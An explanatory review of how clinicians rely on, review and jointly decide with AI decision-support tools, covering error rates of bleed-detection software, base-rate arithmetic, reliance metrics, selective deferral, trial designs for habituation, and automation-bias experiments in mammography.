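# How clinicians rely on, review and jointly decide with AI decision support, and who is accountable

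## Three ways clinicians use an AI system's output

Hospitals and clinics now use AI decision support, which is software that gives a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other health professional) information about a particular patient, such as a flag on a scan, a risk score, a diagnosis, a treatment recommendation or draft text for the patient's record. It uses a learned model, which its makers fitted to many past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. For example, the makers of one product that checks brain scans for bleeding trained it on more than 200,000 scans that radiologists had labelled.

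Older instruments mostly leave interpretation to the clinician. A laboratory analyser gives a potassium level, and the doctor works out what it means. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the field, that AI decision support supplies an interpretation, which enters the clinician's deliberation directly. The accuracy of the diagnosis therefore depends on more than the accuracy of the model. A clinician may act on the output as it stands, check it, or weigh it against her own judgment, and each requires different knowledge of the system's limits.

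### What the clinician sees

Image flags come in two main designs. Triage software puts a notification on the radiologist's worklist, the queue of scans waiting to be read, but doesn't show where the suspected finding is. Detection software draws a box or a coloured heatmap over the suspect region and may add a probability.

A risk score is a number or category that expresses the chance of something that has not yet happened or been confirmed. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, gives the example of software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The guidance covers software with and without a learned model. An alert notifies clinicians when such a score crosses a threshold. For example, sepsis software interrupts the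 nurse or doctor when a patient's values suggest that sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is developing.

Treatment recommendations specify an action. One of the FDA's examples is a recommendation for a specific antibiotic, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is a recommendation for either conservative care or referral to a spine surgeon for chronic low back pain.

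The clinician types a question or a case description into a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply. The answer is in prose, often a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. Drafting tools produce text in the form that will enter the record or reach the patient, such as a summary of a radiologist's findings, discharge papers, or a reply to a patient's message.

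These outputs differ in how much work they take to check. A doctor can check a box on an image by looking at the place it marks. Sánchez argues that checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided, though he offers this as a hypothesis about why such models have helped doctors less than image tools have. A clinician can't directly check a risk score for next year, so she can only ask whether the inputs are right and whether the patient resembles those on whom the makers tested the model. A draft is easy to read, but finding what it leaves out requires checking the full record.

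### Relying, reviewing and deciding jointly

A clinician relies on the AI when she acts on its output without checking it against her own assessment of the case. She reviews the output when she checks it against the evidence and has the power and time to change or reject it. In a joint decision, the clinician and the AI each contribute a judgment or reasons, and either contribution can change the result.

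The sections that follow order the evidence by this division, but it is not an agreed standard. The FDA's guidance distinguishes clinicians who can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation from those who "rely primarily" on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, grade human oversight by what it achieves. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the most demanding grade, the person intervenes only on wrong outputs, and does so well enough that person and AI together outperform either alone.

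The most common terms in policy are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* names both, along with "human in command". *Human Agency and Oversight* defines a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in each of the system's decisions, though this would be impracticable or unwelcome for many systems. It defines a human on the loop as someone who can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. Kandikatla and Radeljić give clinical examples in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025). A researcher who confirms each patient an AI selects for a drug trial is in the loop. Staff are on the loop if they let an AI process reports of non-serious side effects and step in only for those it cannot handle. A human in command has the final say over the system, including the authority to approve, modify or reject its recommendations.

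These terms specify a person's place in the workflow but not what she does there. A radiologist who must sign every report is in the loop whether she studied the scan for five minutes or glanced at the AI's score and signed. She could be relying on the AI, reviewing its output or deciding jointly with it, so distinguishing these three helps in judging what a human contributes.

### One head CT in each mode

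For example, a man falls, hits his head and comes to an emergency department at night. The emergency doctor orders a CT scan of the head, a stack of X-ray slices, to check for bleeding inside the skull. An AI system processes the scan before any radiologist has opened it and flags it for suspected bleeding. In Gaube and colleagues' detailed account of this task, the system can produce a worklist flag, a probability score, a heatmap or box, and a prewritten report. The radiologist may accept, ignore or override any of these, and she signs the report that other doctors act on.

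When clinicians rely on the AI, they act on its output before anyone has read the scan carefully. The emergency doctor calls the neurosurgeon if the scan is flagged and sends the patient home if it isn't. The radiologist may also rely on the AI later, by signing the pre-worded report without reading it. She has the authority to change the result throughout but doesn't use it, so the AI's output becomes the result.

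Radiologists rely on AI in a milder way when they use triage software. The software moves flagged scans up the queue, and the radiologist reads scans in that order without questioning it, but makes the diagnosis herself. One such product, Annalise Enterprise, can raise a scan's priority but never lower it, according to the regulatory summary in FDA (2023). This limits the harm from triage errors, though a scan with a missed bleed still waits while flagged scans move ahead of it.

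A clinician who acts on an AI system's output without examining the case can protect the patient only through what she already knows about the tool. She first needs to know its error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the AI flags, and specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that it leaves unflagged. According to the FDA's summary, Annalise's sensitivity for bleeding between the brain and the skull was 91.4% on thin image slices and 82.4% on thicker ones, with the same threshold for raising a flag. A higher threshold on the thin slices lowered sensitivity to 86.5% and raised specificity from 86.7% to 96.9%. How far a clinician can trust a flag therefore depends on the scanner protocol and the software's settings.

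An emergency doctor also needs to know how often a flag, or the lack of one, is wrong, which these figures do not measure. The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's positive findings that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the same share for its negative findings. Both depend on how common bleeding is among the patients. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, a study of 682 patients, 9.6% of those with minor trauma and 38.4% of those with major trauma had a bleed. Among 1,000 patients with minor trauma, a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, close to the FDA's figures, would flag about 86 of the 96 who are bleeding and about 90 who are not. About half of the flags would be false, but only about 1% of the unflagged patients would have a bleed. Among 1,000 patients with major trauma, only 15% of the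 flags would be false, but more than 6% of the unflagged patients would have a bleed. A doctor who has learned from patients with minor trauma that an unflagged scan is nearly always clean would be wrong to assume the same for patients with major trauma.

A scan may go unflagged because the software found no bleed, because it does not look for that kind of bleed, or because it never processed the scan. The device listing that Innolitics reproduces for one tool that flags bleeds excludes isolated subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding confined to the space around the brain. Gaube and colleagues list further weak points: patients who moved during the scan, streaks from dense material, changes left by surgery, calcium deposits, and scanners or patient groups unlike those in the training data. Sometimes the images never reach the AI's server. Annalise's makers intend it for patients aged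 22 or older and not for ruling out a bleed, so a doctor who sends a patient home because the scan was unflagged is using it outside its stated purpose.

Clinicians cannot easily discover a tool's error rates from their own work, because they see its alerts one patient at a time. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Nobody had recognised this in routine use. To rely on a tool safely, clinicians therefore need someone else to measure its error rates, preferably on the hospital's own patients, and give them the figures.

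When a radiologist reviews an AI's output, she decides whether to accept its proposed result. She opens the scan with the output beside it, or reads the scan first and then turns the output on. She inspects the marked region and the rest of the brain, since the AI may have found one bleed and missed another. She compares what she sees with earlier scans, the patient's history and the tool's known weaknesses. If the AI's box lies over a bright spot that also appears on a scan from two years ago, she concludes that the spot is calcium, overrides the flag and corrects the draft report.

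To review the AI's output, a clinician needs the knowledge required to rely on it, and several other things that no product label can supply. She needs evidence that does not come from the AI, such as the scan itself. A heatmap does not count, because the same system produces it and it can mislead her along with the flag. She also needs the skill to see the error in the particular scan. An emergency doctor who cannot interpret a head CT cannot review the flag, whatever authority the hospital gives him. Gaube and colleagues divide the task in a similar way. To monitor a system, the overseer must have the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, she must have the authority, expertise and willingness to act, as well as an action she can take in the time available.

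Clinicians often lack time to review an AI system's output. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* includes a study in which false flags on head CTs lengthened the radiologist's reading by a median of 1 minute 14 seconds, a meaningful delay in a busy department where most scans are clean. In its guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in full, the FDA treats urgency as nearly decisive in judging whether software enables independent review. A clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so the FDA does not accept that software for such decisions meets this test. Software that predicts cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours therefore fails, although software that predicts them over the coming years can pass.

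A joint decision starts from two judgments. The radiologist reads the scan and commits to an opinion before seeing the AI's output. If the two agree, she issues the report. If they disagree, neither automatically prevails. She looks at the scan again, and department rules may also require a second radiologist to read it. For example, she may have missed a thin line of blood along the inside of the skull that the AI marked. If she finds it on the second look, she changes her reading. If the AI marked tissue that she recognises as altered by an operation, she keeps her reading.

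The line between this and reviewing is not sharp, since a careful reviewer also sometimes changes her mind. They differ in whether the clinician formed her own judgment before seeing the AI's, and whether the AI's could change it. Sánchez recommends something close to this, which he calls calibrated reliance. The clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the output as one piece of evidence and verifies any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors her judgment and she resolves disagreement by deferring to it. He presents these as two ends of a continuum, not as observed types of clinician.

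To weigh a disagreement well, the radiologist needs some sense of where the AI's errors differ from her own. Clinicians tire, settle on a first impression and stop looking once they have found an explanation. A model gives the same output for the same scan at any hour, but it can go wrong when the patients change or when it has learned a misleading shortcut from its training data. A tired radiologist therefore has reason to take an unexpected flag seriously at the end of a night shift, and to trust herself on a scan from an unfamiliar scanner. But their errors may also overlap. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage* names the skull base and the posterior fossa, the lower rear part of the skull, as difficult for AI-assisted reading, and the skull base is also a known source of pitfalls in routine emergency reading. Where radiologist and AI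 tend to miss the same bleeds, their agreement gives little extra assurance. To identify those places, a department would have to compare the AI's mistakes with its own radiologists' mistakes on the same scans.

### The mode on paper and the mode in practice

The software does not determine which of these ways a clinician uses its output. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* notes that hospitals use bleeding-detection systems both to aid radiologists as they read scans and to put urgent scans first. An emergency doctor can rely on a flag that a radiologist reviews ten minutes later. The same radiologist may review the AI's output for the first twenty scans of a shift and rely on it for the last five.

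Official descriptions usually assume that clinicians review the output. Many of the FDA's examples carry the condition that a clinician should review, revise and finalise it. This condition describes how the makers intend people to use the product, but it does not ensure that clinicians have time to do so. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether "they advise" and clinicians "then make decisions" accurately describes how such systems are used. Its example is a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who examines a patient with chest pain and then, as the department's guideline requires, consults an AI system for diagnosis and treatment advice. The decision is formally hers, but she would need a strong reason to depart from a system that her department has told her to use.

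Organisations can push clinicians from reviewing towards relying without changing their policies. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output, and they warn that badly designed oversight can leave a person responsible for preventing harm but without the means to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, makes the general point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. A signed report does not show which mode produced it. Finding out would require knowing whether the radiologist opened the images before she signed, how long she spent on them, and how often she overrides the AI when it is wrong.

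### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Even a clinician with enough time and authority to review an AI system's output may start to rely on it instead. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information contradicts it, and the FDA's guidance distinguishes two errors that result. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the radiologist accepts the flag over the calcium deposit and reports a bleed. An error of omission is failing to act because no prompt came, as when the scan carries no flag, so she reads it less carefully and misses a bleed she would have found without the AI. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with drug-safety alerts, found both kinds of error.

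Errors of omission are harder to guard against, because nothing on the screen prompts the clinician to check. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that the bias seems strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. It also describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. Urgency adds to the problem because hurried clinicians cannot adequately consider other information. Language models may also add to it, because their fluent, confident prose can make an answer seem more certain than it is, though Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly.

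Over-reliance occurs when a clinician follows the AI when it is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. Under-reliance is rejecting the AI when it is right. Frequent false alarms encourage under-reliance, since a radiologist who has dismissed nine false flags in a row is less likely to believe the tenth flag. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

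Relying on an AI system as a way of working is different from over-relying on it. A doctor may have good reason to rely on a well-tested tool for the patients it was built for, even if she occasionally repeats its errors. A radiologist who reviews every scan can still over-rely on the AI if she lets its flags persuade her. High agreement between clinician and AI could reflect either good judgment or deference, because the two lead to different decisions only when the AI is wrong.

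## When a clinician with AI should do better than either alone

Researchers call it complementarity when a clinician and an AI system together do better than either does alone. This can happen only if the two make at least some of their mistakes on different patients and the clinician can tell, often enough, which of them is right. She rarely has proof at the time, so she has to judge from the AI's flag, her own impression and some idea of how often each is wrong. The theory therefore starts with how much a flag should change her mind.

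### What a flag means

Take an AI system with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, looking for a condition that 5% of patients have. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have the condition and the AI flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who don't have it. That makes 140 flags, of which 45, or 32%, are true. Among the 860 patients without a flag, 5 have the condition, which is about 0.6%. As with minor and major head trauma, both figures depend on how common the condition is:

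| Patients who have the condition | Flags that are true | Unflagged patients who have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

Doctors often get this calculation wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example from breast screening. If 1% of women have cancer, and mammography has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Physicians estimating this figure sometimes give the sensitivity instead, which is the share of women with cancer who test positive. Psychologists call the underlying error base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common a condition is. Counting patients, as in the example of 1,000, makes the error less likely, though it still takes some mental arithmetic.

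A model can also learn a wrong base rate. If its makers train it on records from a dengue outbreak, it may later diagnose dengue too often. von Felten and colleagues asked 46 lay people to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, with advice from a model trained either on balanced data or on data with too many dengue cases. The dengue-heavy model made it harder for participants to judge when to follow the advice, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The study had few participants, none recruited as clinicians, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how much it matters in a hospital.

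### Combining the flag with the clinician's own judgment

A clinician who has examined the patient has more to go on than the prevalence. Suppose she puts the chance of a bleed at 20% and then sees that the AI has flagged the scan. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

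The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the flag appears in patients with the condition than in patients without it. For this system it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Her 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, which the flag raises to 9 to 4, or about 69%.

This calculation assumes that her errors and the AI's are independent. Among scans without a bleed, the AI must be no more likely to flag those that look suspicious to her than the rest. Among 100 patients whom she puts at 20%, 20 would have a bleed, and the AI would flag 18 of them. It would also flag 8 of the 80 without a bleed, so 18 of the 26 flagged patients, or 69%, would have one.

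Now suppose that calcium deposits and movement streaks mislead both her and the AI. The AI then tends to go wrong on the same scans that worry her needlessly, and it might flag 24 of the 80 patients without a bleed instead of 8. The effective likelihood ratio falls to 3, because the AI flags 90% of the patients with a bleed and 30% of those without. Only 18 of the 42 flagged patients have a bleed, so she should put the probability of a bleed at about 43%. If she calls the neurosurgeon at anything above 50%, she would not call in this case, but she would have if the AI had wrongly flagged only 8.

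Shared misses weaken an all-clear in the same way. When she puts the chance of a bleed at 5% and the AI raises no flag, her estimate should fall to about 0.6% if their errors are independent. But if the AI misses 30% of the bleeds that look unremarkable to her, instead of the usual 10%, her estimate should fall only to about 1.7%.

She can rarely know which of these figures applies. Manufacturers measure sensitivity and specificity across all the patients in a test set, but she needs to know how often the AI wrongly flags healthy patients whose scans look suspicious to her. To estimate that rate, a hospital would have to take enough of these patients and, for each one, record her opinion before she saw the AI's output, keep the output, and establish the true diagnosis. If the flag arrives before she opens the scan, the hospital can't record an independent opinion. The rate also differs between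 clinicians, because a specialist and a trainee find different scans suspicious.

Overlap can come from shared information as well as shared mistakes. A sepsis score that uses temperature and blood pressure partly repeats the information the doctor used to reach her 20% estimate. If she then applies the score's full likelihood ratio, she counts the shared information twice.

### How well the clinician must choose

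The effect on a whole caseload is easier to see with 100 cases that each have one right answer:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 74 | 16 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 4 |

Alone, the AI gets 90 right and the clinician 80. Assume that when they agree, the shared answer stands. Then only the 22 disagreements with one right answer matter. Let *a* be the share of the AI's 16 useful corrections that she accepts, and *s* the share of her own 6 right answers that she keeps when the AI contradicts them. The team's score is

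74 + 16*a* + 6*s*

If she chose perfectly, the team would reach 96. The team beats the AI's 90 only if 16*a* + 6*s* exceeds 16, which means the right answers she keeps when the AI is wrong must outnumber the useful corrections she rejects. The same condition follows from the accounting in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), where a person improves on the AI only if her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones.

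Doing better than the AI alone is hard when the AI is the more accurate of the two. A clinician who keeps all her right answers still has to accept more than 62.5% of the useful corrections, and one who keeps only half has to accept more than 81%. Improving on her own unaided score is much easier. If she accepts half the corrections and keeps half her right answers, she scores 85, which is five more than she scores alone and five fewer than the AI scores alone. A trial that compared her only with unaided clinicians would show the improvement but not that the AI does better without her.

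Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) named *a* relative AI reliance (RAIR) and *s* relative self-reliance (RSR) in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Researchers measure both by asking people to decide, showing them the AI's advice and letting them decide again. In one group of 100 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. With those shares, the team in the example would score 83. The figures do not transfer to doctors, because the participants were lay people and the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

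How close anyone can get to 96 depends on whether the case contains a clue to whether the clinician or the AI is right. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the AI's errors follow no recognisable pattern, the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average. In the example, the clinician would then accept every AI answer and score 90, with no complementarity. She can do better only where the errors are systematic, for example when she knows that the software mistakes calcium for blood.

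Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this limit into their definition. They compare a real decision-maker with an ideal one, who sees the case and both recommendations and chooses between them as well as that information allows. The most that collaboration can add is the difference between the ideal score and the score of the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The paper divides a real person's shortfall from the ideal score into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

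Suppose the scans do contain enough information to settle all 22 disagreements. A cautious clinician who follows the AI on only 8 of them, and is right to each time, scores 88. Her shortfall is all reliance loss. A colleague who follows it on 16, the ideal number, but picks them at random scores about 87, and his shortfall comes entirely from discrimination loss. The hospital might help the cautious clinician by telling her how accurate the AI is, but that would do little for her colleague, who needs better evidence about each patient.

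### Rival ways of scoring reliance

Researchers disagree on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Another ten used an older method that ignores the person's initial opinion and compares only the advice with the final decision. The remaining two classified cases by whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the measures have had little testing on experts doing their own work.

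The older method can lead to the wrong conclusion. For the clinician who scores 85, the AI is wrong on 10 cases and she ends up wrong on 7 of them, an over-reliance rate of 70%. The AI is right on the other 90 cases and she ends up wrong on 8, an under-reliance rate of 9%. She appears to trust the AI far too much, yet she would score higher if she always followed it. On 4 of the 7 cases counted as over-reliance, she was wrong before she saw the advice, so the AI did not mislead her. Guo and colleagues describe this contradiction in published studies where the team beats the human but not the AI. That result suggests the team followed the AI too little, but the researchers who ran the studies blame over-reliance.

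A single score, such as the share of initial disagreements that end in a right decision (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023), avoids some of this confusion. In the example, this share has to exceed 16 out of 22, or 73%, for the team to beat the AI, and the clinician who scores 85 manages 50%. But one number can't show how she reached that result. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a change to the software can raise accuracy merely by making people follow its advice more often. That seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside medicine. Explanations raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without (40.0%).

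The two shares can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with example cases accepted more of the AI's useful corrections than people who saw only the important features. They also kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw no examples. Whether the team gets more answers right overall depends on whether the clinician or the AI is right more often. In the 100 cases, raising *a* by ten percentage points adds 1.6 right answers and lowering *s* by ten points loses 0.6, a net gain of one. If the clinician were more accurate than the AI, the same changes could lower the score.

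Calculating both shares requires people to give an opinion before they see the advice, which does not happen in many clinical workflows. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore prefer to study people who see the case and the advice at once. They add that people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. But when people see both at once, researchers cannot tell whether the AI changed their minds or merely agreed with them.

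### Letting the AI decide some cases

A hospital could also divide cases between the AI and a clinician, an approach called selective deferral. The AI decides the cases on which it is confident and passes the rest to the clinician to decide, so nobody has to weigh two opinions.

Suppose that the AI decides 80 of the 100 cases and gets 78 right. It passes the other 20 to the clinician, who gets 15 right, where the AI would have got 12. Together they get 93 right, compared with 90 for the AI alone and 80 for the clinician alone, and she reads only a fifth of the cases. Her accuracy on those 20 is 75%, below her usual 80%, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for her too. To improve on the AI alone, she only needs to be more accurate than the AI on the cases it passes to her.

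The arrangement depends on how well the AI's confidence tracks its errors. If the AI handed the clinician 20 cases at random, it would get 72 of the remaining 80 right and she would get 16 of the 20, for a total of 88, which is worse than the AI alone. A model can also be wrong with high confidence about a kind of scan that was not in its training data. Even when deferral works as intended, 2 of the 80 patients in the example receive a wrong answer that no clinician reviews.

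Hospitals can also have the clinician decide every case and show her the software's advice only where it is likely to improve her decision. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) suggest this in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* for tools whose benefit fades as users come to accept or ignore all the advice they see. This approach requires knowing in advance where the clinician needs help, which again takes records of her unaided decisions.

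The case for deferral comes largely from the time that checking takes. In the earlier example, 5% of the 1,000 patients have the condition. If a careful check takes two minutes, checking the 140 flagged scans takes 4 hours 40 minutes and can remove up to 95 false flags, or about 3 minutes per error. Checking the 860 unflagged scans takes nearly 29 hours and can find at most 5 missed patients, or almost 6 hours per patient.

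The clinician also makes mistakes while she checks. If she finds 80% of the missed bleeds and wrongly reports a bleed on 2% of the clean scans, she corrects 4 of the AI's errors and adds about 17 new ones, so fewer scans are read correctly overall. Checking may still be worthwhile, because a missed bleed can kill and a false report may lead only to another scan. On these figures, it is worthwhile if one missed bleed is worse than about four false reports, and if nobody could do more good with the 29 hours elsewhere.

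People make a rough version of this calculation themselves. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people weighed the effort of thinking against its likely benefit and were less inclined to over-rely on AI when a right answer mattered more. A radiologist who has opened 170 clean scans since the last miss has reason to expect little benefit from opening the next one, and telling her to be vigilant does not change that expectation.

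### What reliance measures leave out

All of these scores assume that the clinician's task is to accept or reject an answer. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption leaves out much of what AI does for clinicians and some of the ways it fails them. Clinicians can accept part of a recommendation, such as some aspects of a treatment plan, depending on how urgent the case is. A radiologist who is unsure about a flag may arrange another scan for six hours later instead of accepting or rejecting it.

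Experiments may also give the AI a role that it won't have in practice. Advice that participants consider carefully in a study is useless on a ward if it appears after the doctor has entered her order. The AI's task is also usually only one part of the clinician's. In a study, a wrong diagnosis from the AI counts as misleading if the doctor adopts it, but Sivaraman and colleagues note that the same diagnosis could prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. Clinicians also find uses that the makers did not plan, such as showing an AI's explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague.

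This is a position paper, and it does not measure how large these benefits are. A test prompted by a wrong diagnosis can help, but it can also waste money or harm the patient, and only a study that follows patients can show which happens more often. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of trust and reliance, but they want more realistic experiments. Radiologists, for example, would write their diagnosis in free text as they would for a real patient, and researchers would measure how well clinicians meet their larger goal as well as how well they do the AI's narrow task.

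The framework of Guo and colleagues partly answers the objection because it scores decisions by their payoff, and a researcher can set that payoff to count a missed bleed as far worse than an unnecessary scan. But the clinician still has to choose between two recommendations, so the framework cannot score a third course of action or a clearer conversation with the patient. The direct measures of whether she recognises the AI's mistakes are still *a* and *s*.

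### Clinicians who change as they use the AI

The 100-case example treats *a* and *s* as fixed, but both can change as a clinician grows complacent about a reliable tool or weary of false alarms. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

They propose four separate quantities, which statisticians call estimands, meaning the exact effects that a trial sets out to estimate. Imagine that after six months, clinicians who have never had the AI get 80% of cases right. Those who see it today for the first time get 87%, those who have had it throughout get 84%, and those who had it until today and have just lost it get 78%. The effects are then:

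| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | AI throughout, against never | +4 points |
| Immediate | AI for the first time today, against never | +7 points |
| Habituation | AI throughout, against AI for the first time today | −3 points |
| Skilling | AI until today and then removed, against never | −2 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-day experiment would find the 7-point gain but miss the later decline. A trial that reported only the 4-point gain would not show that the tool had helped more at first, or that training or a better design might recover the difference. A negative skilling effect means clinicians have lost some of their unaided ability.

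A common trial design gets the global effect wrong when users adapt. In it, researchers decide at random for each patient whether the clinician sees the advice, so one clinician works both with and without the AI. Her assisted decisions are then those of someone who has had the AI for only some of her patients, and she might behave differently if she had it for all of them. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for several simple models of behaviour. In one, clinicians agree with the AI more often as their exposure grows, whether or not it is right. Over a long trial, the estimate differs from the true global effect by

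−(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)*β*

where *p* is the share of decisions made with the AI, *μ* is the AI's accuracy, and *β* is the rise in the probability of agreement after long, constant exposure. If half the decisions have AI advice, the AI is right 90% of the time and *β* is 20 percentage points, the trial understates the benefit by 8 points. It may seem odd that growing automation bias should count as a benefit. But when an AI is right nine times in ten, a clinician who defers to it more will be right more often on average, even though she also adopts more of its mistakes. In a model where false alarms teach clinicians to ignore the AI, the trial overstates the benefit instead.

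Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising clinicians rather than patients. Some clinicians would have the AI throughout, some would never have it, some would gain it at staggered times, and some would start with it and lose it at staggered times. This design, a stepped double wedge, can estimate all four effects without bias, but it needs many more clinicians. In their simulations of growing automation bias, it had a smaller overall error than randomising each decision only when there were at least about 175 clinicians if past exposure had a strong effect, or about 3,700 if the effect was weak. A hospital that cares only about the global effect can give the AI to a random half of its clinicians for the whole trial, which requires fewer clinicians.

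The method also assumes that the software stays the same and that clinicians do not influence one another. Language models break the first assumption because their output depends on how each user phrases a question and can change as the model accumulates context about that user. Clinicians who share an office and discuss the tool do influence one another, so researchers may have to randomise whole hospitals, which makes the trial even larger.

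## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

A clinician's ability to keep a right answer when the AI contradicts it (*s* in the 100-case example) is hard to measure when the AI is rarely wrong. If the AI is wrong on 5% of scans, a radiologist who reads 100 scans for a study will see about five errors, and she might have misread some of those scans without the AI. Researchers therefore choose cases with known answers and arrange for the AI, or something they present as an AI, to give wrong advice on a fixed share of them.

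Deliberately giving wrong advice also lets researchers separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the case. A working AI system tends to make mistakes on blurred scans and unusual patients, where clinicians often make mistakes too, so clinicians may score poorly on the cases it gets wrong only because those cases are hard. If researchers choose at random which cases get wrong advice, difficulty can't explain the difference between clinicians' scores with correct and wrong advice.

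Comparing clinicians' accuracy with right and wrong advice can overstate the harm from wrong advice. Suppose clinicians get 70% of cases right unaided, 85% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice is 35 percentage points, but wrong advice lowers accuracy by only 20 points from the unaided level. The other 15 points are the gain from right advice. Separating the two effects requires measuring how clinicians do without advice, which some much-cited experiments don't do.

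### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

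| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

On average, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct category for two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and very experienced radiologists did so for five or six. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than moderately or very experienced ones did. The average bias score was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

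When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups scored within three points of each other. A department that observed its staff only while the tool was working well would see almost no difference between a novice and an expert.

The radiologists had an AI suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how they would have rated the 12 cases without one. Accuracy fell partly because they lost the help of correct suggestions, and some of the experts' advantage may come from reading mammograms better, with or without AI. A wrong category can also be one that is too high, which can lead to an unnecessary further test rather than a missed cancer.

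In July 2026, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published a newer experiment that includes the missing baseline, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. The product had actually made the errors used in the test, but they were far more common in the test set than they would be in a screening clinic. Of the 60 cases, 14 were cancers that the AI had missed and 14 were women without cancer in whom it had marked something suspicious.

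On the cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. This counts as harm because the readers had found many of these cancers unaided. Eye tracking recorded fewer fixations on these cases with the AI (0.44 per second instead of 0.47) and shorter ones, which is consistent with readers searching less when nothing prompts them. But these differences are small, and every reader did the unaided round first, so something other than the AI could have changed between the rounds.

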